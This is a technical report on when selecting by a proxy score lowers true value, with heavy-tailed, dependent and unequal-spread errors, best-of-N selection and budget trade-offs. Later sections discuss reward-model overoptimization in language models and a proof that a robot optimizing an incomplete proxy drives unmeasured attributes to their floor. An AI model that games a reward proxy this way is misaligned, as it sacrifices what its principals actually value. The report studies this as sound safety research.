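Replacing one average with the other requires slightly stronger assumptions than replacing one probability with the other, because a few options with enormous values could change an average. If the error follows a power law and both tails of V fall at least as fast as some exponential, the difference between the two averages goes to zero whatever the dependence between error and value. Let d(t) be a large multiple of ln t. Options with V outside ±d(t) are too rare to matter. Among the rest, the two groups differ only in options whose errors lie within d(t) of the threshold. These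 options make up a fraction of either group that is at most of order d(t)/t, and their values lie within ±d(t), so they change the average by at most order d(t)²/t.

The lower tail of V matters here because a large negative value can cancel a large error. An option with an error of 1,000 and a value of −1,000 scores zero, so nobody selects it. Foss and Richards likewise need an extra condition when their variables can be negative.

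If the error is independent of value, the options with extreme errors are a random sample, so their average value is E[V], as in Theorem 5. If extreme errors instead occur mostly among low-value options, the average is below E[V] and strong selection causes a loss.

The top 1% by score differs from the top 1% by error alone in options near the cutoff, where a higher value can lift an option over it. To first order, this raises the average true value by r/t times the variance of V among options with errors near t, where r is the tail index of the error. This correction to the approximation vanishes as t grows, but it can be substantial at ordinary selected fractions.

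### The same quantity in insurance

Actuaries also study E[V | U > t]. If V and X are the losses of two lines of business, this is the average loss of the first line when the company's total loss exceeds t, usually called the marginal expected shortfall. The mathematics is the same even though high values are bad for an insurer and good for a diner. Li (2023), in *Asymptotic results on tail moment and tail central moment for dependent risks*, explains that regulators and companies use it to measure how much one component contributes to a crisis and to divide capital between components.

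Some authors use the name for the average of one variable when a second variable, rather than the total, is extreme. *Risk contagion under regular variation and asymptotic tail independence* (2016) uses this definition, which corresponds to E[V | X > t]. By the argument above, the two definitions nearly agree when the second variable has a much heavier tail than the first.

The most relevant theorem comes from Asimit, Furman and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotics for Risk Capital Allocations based on Conditional Tail Expectation*. For an option of true value v, let g(v) be its chance of an extreme error relative to the average option's:

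g(v) = the limit of P(X > t, given V = v) / P(X > t) as t grows.

An option with g(v) = 2 is twice as likely as average to have an extreme error. The theorem assumes that

- V and X are non-negative, with power-law tails (up to slowly varying factors) and tail indices above 1;
- the ratio approaches g(v) at a uniform rate over all v;
- g is positive and bounded, and also behaves like a power of v, possibly the zeroth, when v is large.

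Writing r for the tail index of V, the result for two variables is

E[V | U > t] ≈ (E[V g(V)] P(X > t) + (r/(r − 1)) t P(V > t)) / (P(X > t) + P(V > t)).

The first term in the numerator comes from options with a huge error, and the second from options with a huge true value. If the tail index of V exceeds that of X by more than one, the second term vanishes in the limit and the average true value tends to E[V g(V)]. Since g averages 1 over all options, the true gain tends to Cov(V, g(V)). This is the passing-probability identity with g in place of w. The required gap is the same as under independence.

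Asimit and colleagues also work out the boundary case, in which t P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to a constant c. The options with huge true value then add c r/(r − 1) to the limit. If the gap between the tail indices is smaller than one, this contribution grows without bound, as it does under independence, so no dependence covered by the theorem can turn the gain into a loss in the limit.

A form of dependence from Shen, Wang and Xie (2026), in *The asymptotic behavior of systemic expected shortfall and marginal expected shortfall*, gives an example with numbers. They model each loss as a basic loss multiplied by a random weight, and allow the two factors to depend on each other. In one family of joint distributions, the relative chance of an extreme basic loss depends only on the rank of the weight. Applied to value and error, it becomes

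g(v) = 1 + γ(2G(v) − 1),

where G(v) is the share of options worth less than v and γ is between −1 and 1. Shen and colleagues check their formulas for positive γ with ten million simulated draws, but a negative γ is what makes poor options error-prone. At γ = −0.9, the worst options are 1.9 times as likely as average to have an extreme error, and the best only 0.1 times.

Let V follow a power law with tail index 4 and minimum 1, and let X have tail index 2. The average option is worth 1.33, but under strong selection on the proxy, the average value of the selected options falls to 1.16. At this γ, the formula for g means that such selection is like drawing two options at random and keeping the worse one nine times in ten, and drawing one at random otherwise. Shuffling the errors among the options would bring the average back to 1.33.

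Many other actuarial results are less helpful here because they describe only the part of E[V | U > t] that grows in proportion to t. Asimit and colleagues make this point about one of their own theorems. When V has a much lighter tail than X, the theorem shows only that the average of V is small compared with t. That is compatible with a gain or a loss, and the constant E[V g(V)] is needed to tell which.

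### An exponential value with a power-law error

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case with much stronger dependence. True value is exponential with mean 1. For an option of value v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v((x/η)^r − 1)) for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error. (They write b for r + 1, the power in the density.) An equivalent recipe is to draw E from an exponential distribution with mean 1, independently of V, and set

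X = η(1 + E/V)^(1/r).

The error X grows without bound as V approaches zero. Averaged over all options, P(X > x) = (η/x)^r, so the error follows a power law with tail index r.

The link between error and value looks milder among ordinary options. Of two options drawn at random, the better one has the smaller error three times in four. But strong selection leaves almost nothing of value.

Let s be the selected fraction, and consider first the fraction s of options with the highest errors, which are those with (X/η)^r above 1/s. An option of value v belongs to this group with probability exp(−v(1/s − 1)). Multiplying this probability by the density of V, e^(−v), gives e^(−v/s), which is proportional to the density of an exponential distribution with mean s. The average true value in the group is therefore exactly s.

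The options with the highest scores are almost the same group, so the average true value among the selected options is asymptotically equal to the selected fraction. Majka and El-Mhamdi's expansions agree, since P(U > t) and E[V | U > t] both have the leading term (η/t)^r. The top 1% have an average true value of about 0.01, compared with 1 at the start and about 1 after shuffling. If r = 2 and η = 10, the top 1% starts at a score of about 100 and has an average score of about 200, of which only about 0.01 is true value.

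Majka and El-Mhamdi present this as a strong Goodhart's law that includes the earlier findings of El-Mhamdi and Hoang. However, the average goes to 1 if the errors are independent and to 0, the lowest value V can take, in the dependent example. The loss is limited to 1 only because no option is worth less than 0.

How soon the damage appears depends on the scale of the errors. With η = 0.1 and r = 2, the average error is 0.2, a fifth of the average true value, so the proxy works very well at first.

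| Threshold | Selected fraction | Average true value | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79% | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 0.12% | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.015% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 0.0045% | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 20 | 0.0025% | 0.002 | −0.998 |

The exponential tail of V supplies most of the high scores until the chooser keeps only about one option in a thousand, and beyond that the power-law error supplies most of them. Selection becomes worse than a random draw when the chooser keeps fewer than about one option in 14,000. After shuffling, the average would also peak and decline, but it would never fall below 1. Testing the proxy on a few thousand options would reveal little about what happens under stricter selection.

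### Tail weight by threshold and by fraction

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the fall is faster when the error has a lighter tail, because E[V | U > t] behaves like (η/t)^r, which falls faster in t when r is larger. This seems to contradict other work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that long-tailed errors favour Goodhart's law, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* summarizes the results as getting worse as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to V's.

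Majka and El-Mhamdi's conclusion is correct as a statement about thresholds. But a lighter tail means that fewer options pass a given threshold, and the selected fraction falls at exactly the same rate as the average true value. The table shows the result for η = 10.

| | Tail index 2 | Tail index 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average V above a threshold of 50 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Average V above a threshold of 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
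| Average V in the top 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average V in the top 1%, errors shuffled | 1.02 | 1.15 |

At a threshold of 100, the population with the lighter tail looks a hundred times worse, but only one in 10,000 of its options passes, compared with one in 100 for the heavier tail. When the selected fraction is the same, the tail index doesn't affect the leading term.

Changing r from 2 to 4 in the formula for X replaces (1 + E/V)^(1/2) with (1 + E/V)^(1/4), which changes the size of every error but not their order. Once errors dominate the scores, a chooser who keeps a fixed fraction of the options therefore ends up with the same ones regardless of the tail index, so a lighter tail is not a danger in itself.

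The tail of the error thus determines how soon errors dominate the ranking, and so when the approximation starts to apply, while the error's dependence on value determines what the top options are worth from then on. In the last row of the table, the lighter tail leaves more gain after shuffling because errors dominate less completely. In the row above, the dependence has already removed nearly all the value in both populations.

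### A weak link

The harm can occur with a weaker link than Majka and El-Mhamdi's. Let the true value V and another variable Z be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of −0.3. Suppose the error is an increasing function of Z that follows a power law, so options have the same ranking by error as by Z. The error then has a heavy tail, but its rank is only weakly linked to the true value.

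Among the options with the highest errors, the average true value is −0.3 times the selection intensity. This average is −0.80 in the top 1% by error and −1.48 in the top one in a million. These figures don't depend on the tail index, because stretching Z doesn't change its ranks. The averages for the top options by score approach these figures as errors come to dominate the score.

With tail index 2 and a smallest error of 1, the loss in the top 1% is still below its limit. The threshold is about 10 and the correction for choosing by score is about 0.2, so the loss is about 0.6. Shuffling the errors would turn this loss into a gain of about 0.2. For the top one in a million, the threshold is about 1,000 and the correction is only 0.002. If the smallest error is 10, the loss in the top 1% is 0.78.

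The contrast with the jointly normal case is clearest for tail index 3, where the error's variance is 0.75, less than the variance of V. If value and error were jointly normal with those variances, no correlation between them could make selection harmful. Here, a correlation of −0.3 in the underlying normal variables produces a loss of just over 1 in the top 0.01%. The error's smaller variance still ensures that score and value are positively correlated over the whole population, but it doesn't rule out a loss among the highest scores.

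The loss has no upper limit, since V can be arbitrarily negative, but it grows very slowly as selection tightens. It doubles from 0.80 to 1.60 only when the selected fraction falls to about one in eight million.

This example also falls outside the theorem of Asimit and colleagues. Ever larger errors go with ever lower values, so the relative chance g(v) goes to zero for every fixed v. The direct argument for light-tailed values still applies. In actuarial language, V and X are "asymptotically independent", which, as *Risk contagion under regular variation and asymptotic tail independence* explains, means that very high values of both together are extremely unlikely. This property does not prevent a loss, because it also holds in the harmful case, where the proxy's extreme errors never fall on excellent options.

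### A harmful feature with a heavy tail

In the examples so far, bad options have large errors, but the size of the error does not itself reduce the value. In the feature model V = q − kf and U = q + mf, the error is (m + k)f, so an f large enough to make the error extreme also makes the value very low.

In the essay example, q is the quality of the argument, f is the amount of padding, m = 1 and k = 0.5. Quality is still normal with mean 0 and variance 1, but f now follows a power law with tail index 3 and a minimum of 1, so most essays have a little padding and a few have far more.

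Marks are a passable proxy for true value by the usual statistics. The padding has variance 0.75, so km Var(f) is 0.375, well below the variance of q. The correlation between marks and true value is 0.43. The last column of the table shows the gain in a jointly normal population with the same variances and covariance.

| Selected fraction | Average padding | True gain | True gain if jointly normal |
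|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 6.6 | −1.8 | 1.26 |
| 0.1% | 14.9 | −6.4 | 1.59 |
| One in a million | 150 | −74 | 2.34 |

At 10%, the heavy tail makes little difference. At 1%, the chooser would do better with a random draw.

The 0.1% of essays with the most padding have more than 10 units each and average 15, compared with an average of 1.5 for all essays. The extra 13.5 units lower an essay's value to the reader by 6.75. Choosing by marks rather than by padding alone reduces the net loss to 6.4, mostly because a better argument can lift an essay over the threshold. As selection gets stronger, the contribution of q shrinks toward zero and the loss from padding keeps growing.

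With the errors shuffled, the gain in the top 0.1% is about 0.2, and it tends to zero under stronger selection. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from the dependence of error on value.

In this model, unlike Majka and El-Mhamdi's, the tail index matters when the selected fraction is fixed. The average padding in the top fraction s is about (r/(r − 1)) s^(−1/r). Lowering the tail index from 3 to 2, with the same minimum, raises the average padding in the top 0.1% to 63 units and their loss from padding from 6.75 to about 31. The same essays are selected in both cases, but the heavier tail adds more padding to the worst ones, so true value also has a heavier lower tail.

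The approximation E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V | X > t] needs care here because V is hugely negative when X is huge. With m = 1 and k = 0.5, an essay that scores 100 through padding has an error of 150 and a true value of about −50. The essays that score above 100 are therefore roughly those with errors above 150, rather than above 100. Selecting the same fraction of essays by score and by error avoids the problem, because ranking essays by error gives the same order as ranking them by padding.

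### When quality also has a heavy tail

If the quality of arguments has a heavy tail too, a very high mark can come from a brilliant argument or from a vast amount of padding. Suppose that q and f are independent and have the same tail index r, and let p be the probability that q caused a very high score. It is the share that q contributes to the upper tail of U:

p = the limit of P(q > t) / (P(q > t) + P(mf > t)).

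Given a score above t, whichever part caused it averages about rt/(r − 1), and the other part is ordinary. A score that comes from q brings the same amount of true value. A score that comes from padding costs k/m of that amount. Therefore

E[V | U > t] ≈ (r/(r − 1)) t (p − (1 − p)k/m).

True value grows without limit if p/(1 − p) is above k/m, and falls without limit if it is below. For the essays, with m = 1 and k = 0.5, true value grows without limit only if more than a third of the very highest marks come from good arguments.

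Li's main theorem supports this calculation if it is applied to the two parts of the score, q and mf, rather than to V and X. Li proves that when several risks have tails of the same weight and rarely become extreme together, each one's average during a crisis is proportional to its share of the total tail. The risks can also take negative values, and Li finds that their lower tails do not affect the result, even if they are as heavy as the upper ones. V and X do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a huge amount of padding makes both extreme at once.

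The theorem also has a version for a class of lighter tails that includes the log-normal distribution. If q and mf have proportional tails, the factor r/(r − 1) becomes 1 and the sign condition stays the same. For a broader class of heavy tails, *Tail behavior of randomly weighted sums with interdependent summands* (2025) gives bounds of the same form, which multiply a component's own tail average by its share of the total tail.

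If q and f have the same distribution, p/(1 − p) equals m^(−r), and selection helps in the limit when k m^(r − 1) is below 1. With k = 0.5, selection helps as long as the grader gives padding fewer than 1.41 marks per unit if the tail index r is 3, fewer than 2 if r is 2, and fewer than 4 if r is 1.5. The limit is also 2 in the jointly normal model with equal variances. The grader can overrate padding more when the tail is heavier, because multiplying f by m makes scores above t more common by a factor of m^r, which is smaller when r is smaller.

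This forgiveness depends on q having a tail as heavy as f's. If f's tail is even slightly heavier, p goes to zero and the loss eventually grows in proportion to the threshold. A few excellent essays can no longer keep the average up, as they could when extreme errors were merely common among poor options, because each unit of score from padding now lowers an essay's true value. If q has the heavier tail, p goes to one and even a grader who badly overrates padding will eventually select good essays.

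## Harm without correlation: when bad options have the more extreme errors

An error is unbiased if it averages zero at every true value. Its product with value then also averages zero, so error and value have zero covariance. In a jointly normal population, zero covariance makes the error independent of value, which rules out a loss. In other populations, the spread of the error can still depend on value. Strong selection then favours the options whose scores vary most, and these may be the bad ones.

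*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a hiring problem in which an employer has unbiased estimates of candidates' quality but does not know that the estimates are noisier for group A than for group B. If quality is normal with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the noise has standard deviation 2 in group A and 0.5 in group B, a candidate from group A is about 25 times as likely as one from group B to score above 3. When the groups are equally good, the employer still gains from selecting by score, though less than with precise estimates. When the noisier group is also the weaker one, the shortlist fills up with weaker candidates.

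### A tail that thickens as value falls

El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independent error in all their theorems except the last, Theorem 6, which concerns how bad Goodhart's law can get. It states that the average true value of the selected options can fall to minus infinity, even if the error has mean zero and the same variance ε² at every true value.

In their construction, −V is exponential with mean 1, so no option is worth more than 0 and the average is −1. For an option of value v, a fair coin decides between two kinds of error. One is a fixed negative number. The other is a positive draw from a power law with tail index

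3 + 1/(1 − v).

The negative number cancels the mean of the power law, and the power law's minimum is chosen to make the variance ε². The negative number printed in the paper is twice as large as it should be, but the proof does not depend on it. The tail index is 4 for the best options, 3.5 for an option worth −1 and 3.25 for one worth −3, and it approaches 3 as value falls.

These differences are minor at low thresholds. With ε = 1, an option worth 0 is 13 times as likely as one worth −3 to score above 2. At a threshold of 100, however, the option worth −3 is 26 times as likely to pass. As the threshold rises, the worse of any two options eventually becomes more likely to pass, and its advantage then grows without limit. Selection never settles at any value, however low, because a still lower value always has a thicker tail.

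How fast the average falls depends on a trade-off, since very bad options have thicker tails but are also rarer. An option worth −h has density e^(−h) and passes a high threshold t with a chance roughly proportional to t^(−3 − 1/(1 + h)). The product is

t^(−3) exp(−h − ln t/(1 + h)),

which is largest when (1 + h)² = ln t. A typical selected option is therefore worth about 1 − √(ln t). El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof gives the same rate as a bound, with a much smaller constant. Numerical integration for ε = 1 gives the following.

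| Threshold | Selected fraction | Average true value | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 in 40,000 | −1.14 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | −1.88 | −0.88 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | −3.5 | −2.5 |

Reaching an average true value of −10 would take a threshold with 46 digits. "Infinitely bad" is correct as a limit, but nobody could select hard enough to get near it. The change of sign between the first two rows matters more in practice. The proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with true value and works well for the top 0.4%, but the top one in 40,000 are slightly worse on average than a random draw.

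Shuffling the errors would remove the loss. The shuffled error still has a power-law tail and V has no upper tail, so Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues applies and the average returns to −1.

### A light-tailed example

This kind of harm can occur even when errors are light-tailed. Let true value V be standard normal. If V lies between −3 and −1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Everywhere else the error is zero, so the proxy is exact for 84% of options, including all the good ones. The error is unbiased, uncorrelated with V and light-tailed. Its variance over the whole population is 0.63, and the proxy's correlation with V is 0.78.

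As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches −1. Since V averages zero, each average in the table is also the true gain. The last column shows the same selected fraction after shuffling.

| Threshold | Selected fraction | Average V | Average V, errors shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.52 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.35% | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.057% | −1.01 | 1.34 |
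| 5 | 0.011% | −1.28 | 1.55 |

When bad options have the more extreme errors, mild selection works better because the good options have smaller errors. The dependence between error and true value becomes very harmful once the chooser keeps fewer than about one option in a thousand.

An option with an exact score passes only if V itself exceeds t, which has a probability that falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). For an option in the noisy range, the density of the error that lifts it to a score of exactly t is proportional to

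exp(−(t − v)²/8) = exp(−t²/8) exp(tv/4) exp(−v²/8).

The factor exp(−t²/8) falls much more slowly than exp(−t²/2), so noisy options dominate the selection at large t. Among these, the factor exp(tv/4) gives more weight to higher values, increasingly so as t grows. The selection therefore concentrates towards −1, the best value in the noisy range. Its average approaches −1 slowly from below and is about −1.15 at a threshold of 20.

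Giving every option the same error variance does not prevent the harm. Suppose that options outside the noisy range get an error of +2 or −2 with equal probability. Every option's error then has mean 0 and variance 4. But the errors outside the noisy range never exceed 2, while the normal errors inside it have no upper bound, so the limit as the threshold rises is still −1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's reassuring result for light-tailed value and error does not carry over to the original example, which is not jointly normal. V still varies more than the error, but the limit is plus infinity under independence and −1 under dependence.

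### Spread counts for more than value

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers true values in a bounded range. The error at value v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous and has its maximum at a single value. The paper proves that as N grows, the average true value under best-of-N tends to that value, wherever in the range it lies. If that value is below the average of all options, strong selection is worse than a random draw.

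The proof compares how likely different true values are to produce the same very high score u. Apart from smaller terms, the logarithm of the density of u at value v is

−u²/(2σ(v)²) + uv/σ(v)².

The u² term depends on v only through the spread, while v itself enters through the u term, so for large u even a small difference in spread outweighs any difference in value. If all the spreads are equal, the u² term is the same for every option and selection favors the highest value, as it does under independence. In the light-tailed example above, the spread is equally large across a range of values, so selection favors higher values within that range and the limit is its upper end.

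Gui and colleagues extend this ordering to errors of different shapes, ranking first by heaviest tail, then by largest spread, and only then by highest value. In Theorem 6, the tails determine the outcome, but unlike in the bounded case, no single value has the heaviest tail.

Their simulations show that the effect can appear at ordinary values of N. True value was uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, and the spread of the error rose or fell exponentially with value. They tested six overall correlations between proxy and value, from 0.5 to 0.95, and increased N to 512. When the best options had the widest errors, true value was highest at N = 512 in all six cases. When the worst options had the widest errors, true value fell significantly from an earlier peak in four of the six. The largest fall, 1.94 on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, left the result worse than random selection. One of the failing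 proxies had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so it would have seemed acceptable on an ordinary test.

In other cases, the limit is too remote to matter. Suppose an investor estimates profits and losses with normally distributed percentage errors, and the best possible profit is 2 and the worst possible loss is 3. The worst loss then has the widest error, so selecting for ever higher estimates eventually picks the worst investments. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 20%, the estimate for a loss of 3 is less likely to exceed a threshold than the estimate for a profit of 2 until the threshold reaches 12, and either estimate would need an error of 25 standard deviations to get that high.

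When options are simply right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the N at which the trouble starts. Let the scores of right and wrong answers be normal, with a higher mean for right answers and a larger standard deviation for wrong ones. Best-of-N then improves at first, but its accuracy eventually goes to zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at about

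N = exp(D²/(2S²)),

where D is the difference between the means and S the difference between the standard deviations. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at an N of about 7. If theirs is 1.2, it comes at about 270,000. The formula ignores how common right answers are, and Yano and colleagues present it as a rough scale rather than the exact best N. Still, it shows how much depends on a difference in spread that few people would think to measure.

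### When removing errors makes selection worse

Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues, the favorable result for light-tailed error, requires the error to be independent of the true value. In a footnote, they ask whether it would be enough for the error to be unbiased and light-tailed at every true value. In their counterexample, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They give the limit of the average true value as 0.

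The limit is 1. The noisy range is symmetric around 0, which may be why 0 looks right, but the weight on a value v again grows like exp(tv/4), so the selected values concentrate towards the upper end of the range. Convergence is slow. The average true value is 0.33 among options that score exactly 5, 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.96 at a score of 100.

The correction changes the result from no gain to a modest gain, but the original point still holds. If every option had an independent error with variance 4, options with a score of t would have an average true value of t/5, which has no upper limit. The counterexample removes the error from almost a third of the options, including all the best ones, and the average true value at a given score can no longer rise above 1. Among the top-scoring one in a million options, the average drops from 2.2 to about 0.6, because the best options no longer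 get lucky errors and are outscored by mediocre options that still do.

Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that if the selected fraction is fixed, shrinking all errors in the same proportion never lowers the average true value of the selected options, however error and value depend on each other. Suppose every error is multiplied by α, and t is the threshold that keeps the selected fraction fixed. An option of value v then passes if its original error exceeds (t − v)/α. Plotted against v, this requirement is a falling straight line that gets steeper as α shrinks, so the lines for two different α cross once. Reducing α makes passing harder for options with values below the crossing and easier for those above it. Because the selected fraction is fixed, any options that drop out are replaced by better ones.

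Even with this guarantee, the limit in Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang is still minus infinity after every error is halved, though the loss may come later. In practice, someone who improves a proxy is also unlikely to shrink all its errors equally. For instance, more careful checking of the options that already look good could leave the largest errors unchanged.

### Light-tailed reward models and falling performance

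In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which stood in for true human preferences. Optimizing against a small model, whether by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, first raised the larger model's score and then lowered it. Heavy-tailed independent error could produce this pattern, so Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward models have heavy tails.

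Kwa and colleagues examined a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on generated text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail while a standard estimate of the tail index was compatible with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated text because it is closer to what a real language model produces.

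They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores, because random samples reveal little about the extreme tail. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but the chat model would almost never produce it. Giving this answer 1% of the time would raise the model's average score by less than 0.03. By the usual measure of distance between models, this change is as large as always choosing the best of about 1.7 million answers, which would raise the score far more. The search therefore found no way to reach enormous scores with only a small change to the model, though it covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

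Kwa and colleagues concluded that light-tailed, independent error could not explain the result of Gao and co-authors, and suggested that the error depends on true value. Training for high error may activate features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

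Some later evidence supports the heavy-tail explanation for training. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the researchers stretched a reward model's scores so that the highest ones became extreme, without changing their order. When they trained on these scores with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the evaluation reward rose and then collapsed. But stretching the scores cannot explain why Gao and co-authors also saw a fall with best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

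Light-tailed scores also do not guarantee light-tailed errors. If the worst options have hugely negative true values that the proxy misses, the true value V has a heavy lower tail and the error X has a heavy upper tail, and the two cancel in the proxy score U. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unusual and do not expect it in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think something similar may well happen when a test cannot measure how badly an algorithm will do after deployment, though they call their discussion speculative.

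A fall in average true value does not rule out independent error, even when the error is light-tailed, because light tails guarantee a favorable result only in the limit. In the last column of the light-tailed table, the error is independent and light-tailed, yet average true value falls from 1.25 to 1.07 before it rises again. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, likewise found that a stricter cutoff can lower the average value of what passes, even when the assessments are unbiased. For bounded V, Gui and colleagues show that an independent error avoids such dips for every distribution of V if and only if its density is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Normal errors meet this condition, but a mixture of many small errors and a few large ones usually does not. A fall from a peak is therefore weak evidence that the error depends on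 true value, but a fall below the average under random selection is conclusive, because independent error cannot cause one.

Gui and colleagues found such losses when they tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were right less often than average, and all six involved writing short programs. In one of these, with a Starling 7B model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. Accuracy fell even with only two programs to choose from, which points to a plain bias towards wrong programs. Eurus-RM-7B fits the pattern of unequal spread better, because its accuracy rose slightly with two programs, then fell by 5.9 points as the number grew to 32.

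## Fixed budgets: when what is measured uses up what is not

Even without noise, a proxy's error can be highest where true value is lowest. This happens when something the proxy measures and something it ignores draw on the same limited supply of money, time or attention. The highest-scoring options are then those that use almost all of that supply on what the proxy measures.

### Ten units of teaching time

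A school has ten units of teaching time. It spends s₁ of them on skills that appear in a standardized test and the other s₂ = 10 − s₁ on everything else, such as discussion and creative work. Both uses matter equally, and the first unit of either matters more than the tenth:

V = ln s₁ + ln s₂

U = ln s₁.

The error is X = −ln s₂. It has no random part, because the split determines the score, the value and the error. It is large only when the school leaves almost no time for anything outside the test.

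Suppose the school starts at s₁ = 2 and keeps moving time to the tested skills. True value changes at the rate 1/s₁ − 1/s₂, which is positive until the split is even. V rises from 2.77 to a peak of 3.22 at s₁ = 5, returns to 2.77 at s₁ = 8, and then falls without limit as s₂ approaches zero. The score rises the whole way, so the school can't tell from it when the reform stops helping.

Now suppose there are many schools, with s₁ spread uniformly between 0 and 10, and a chooser keeps those with the highest scores.

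| Selected fraction | Average true value | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.61 | 0 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 2.61 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.25 | −1.35 |
| 1% | −1.00 | −3.61 |
| 0.1% | −3.30 | −5.91 |
| One in a million | −10.2 | −12.8 |

Discarding the worst fifth by score is about the best the chooser can do. Keeping the top half gains nothing, because each split has a mirror image of the same value. For example, a school with a nine-to-one split is worth as much as a school with a one-to-nine split. With a cutoff at s₁ = 9, half of the schools worth less than 2.20 pass, but no school worth more does. Since better schools pass less often than worse ones, selection causes a loss by the passing-probability identity.

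Across all schools, the correlation between score and value is 0.42. Selecting the top 1% of a jointly normal population with the same variances and covariance would produce a gain of 0.95. Shuffling the errors would also produce a gain, but because the error is an exponential variable shifted by a constant, this gain levels off at exactly one third once the selected fraction is two thirds or less.

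### A bounded score and an unlimited loss

No school can score above ln 10, or 2.30. Selecting the top 1% instead of the top 10% raises the average score by 0.05 but lowers the average true value by 2.26. For a small selected fraction α, the gain in true value is approximately 1 + ln α, so each tenfold reduction in α lowers it by about 2.3.

Here the error's upper tail mirrors the part of V's lower tail that the proxy misses, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's speculative case. They infer that the harm may then depend less on the measure than on the goal and the available options.

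The school example supports the inference. Suppose true value is −1/√s₁ − 1/√s₂ and the score is −1/√s₁. The score still increases with s₁, so the chooser keeps the same schools as before. But true value now has a power-law lower tail, and its average falls from −1.3 over all schools to −6.6 in the top 1% and −64 in the top 0.01%. Each hundredfold tightening now multiplies the loss by roughly ten, whereas with logarithms it added a fixed amount.

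A long lower tail in V is not enough to cause harm, though. Half of the very bad schools in this example are bad because they spend almost no time on tested skills, and the proxy correctly gives them low scores. The harm comes from the other half, which spend almost no time on untested skills, because the proxy does not measure that shortage.

### Many attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person cares about. The person can give a robot, their word for any AI agent, a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. In this report's notation, their assumptions are:

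- true value V is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute;
- the proxy U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of the J attributes it includes;
- a state is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the robot changes the world gradually and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

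The robot does not aim to harm anyone and makes no mistakes about the proxy. If the process settles at a state, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could raise the proxy score further by slightly reducing a missing attribute and using the freed resources to increase a measured one.

Reaching a floor need not be a disaster, and their Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that for every level u, the states within the budget that are worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either over budget or worse than u. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, any level u and any missing attribute, full optimization of the proxy eventually takes true value down to u or below,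 provided that attribute's floor is low enough.

If the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, reducing the missing attribute slightly makes room to increase a measured one, provided the floor is low enough to permit the reduction. The new state is feasible and has a higher score, so it must be worth less than u. The best score overall is therefore higher than the best score compatible with a value of at least u, and a robot that gets close enough to the overall best must end up in a state worth less than u. Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if compactness fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

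They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to interpret. Define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂V/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. Compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, if value and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number. In the school example, the sensitivities are 1/s₁ and 1/s₂. Moving time to the tested skills helps while the first is larger.

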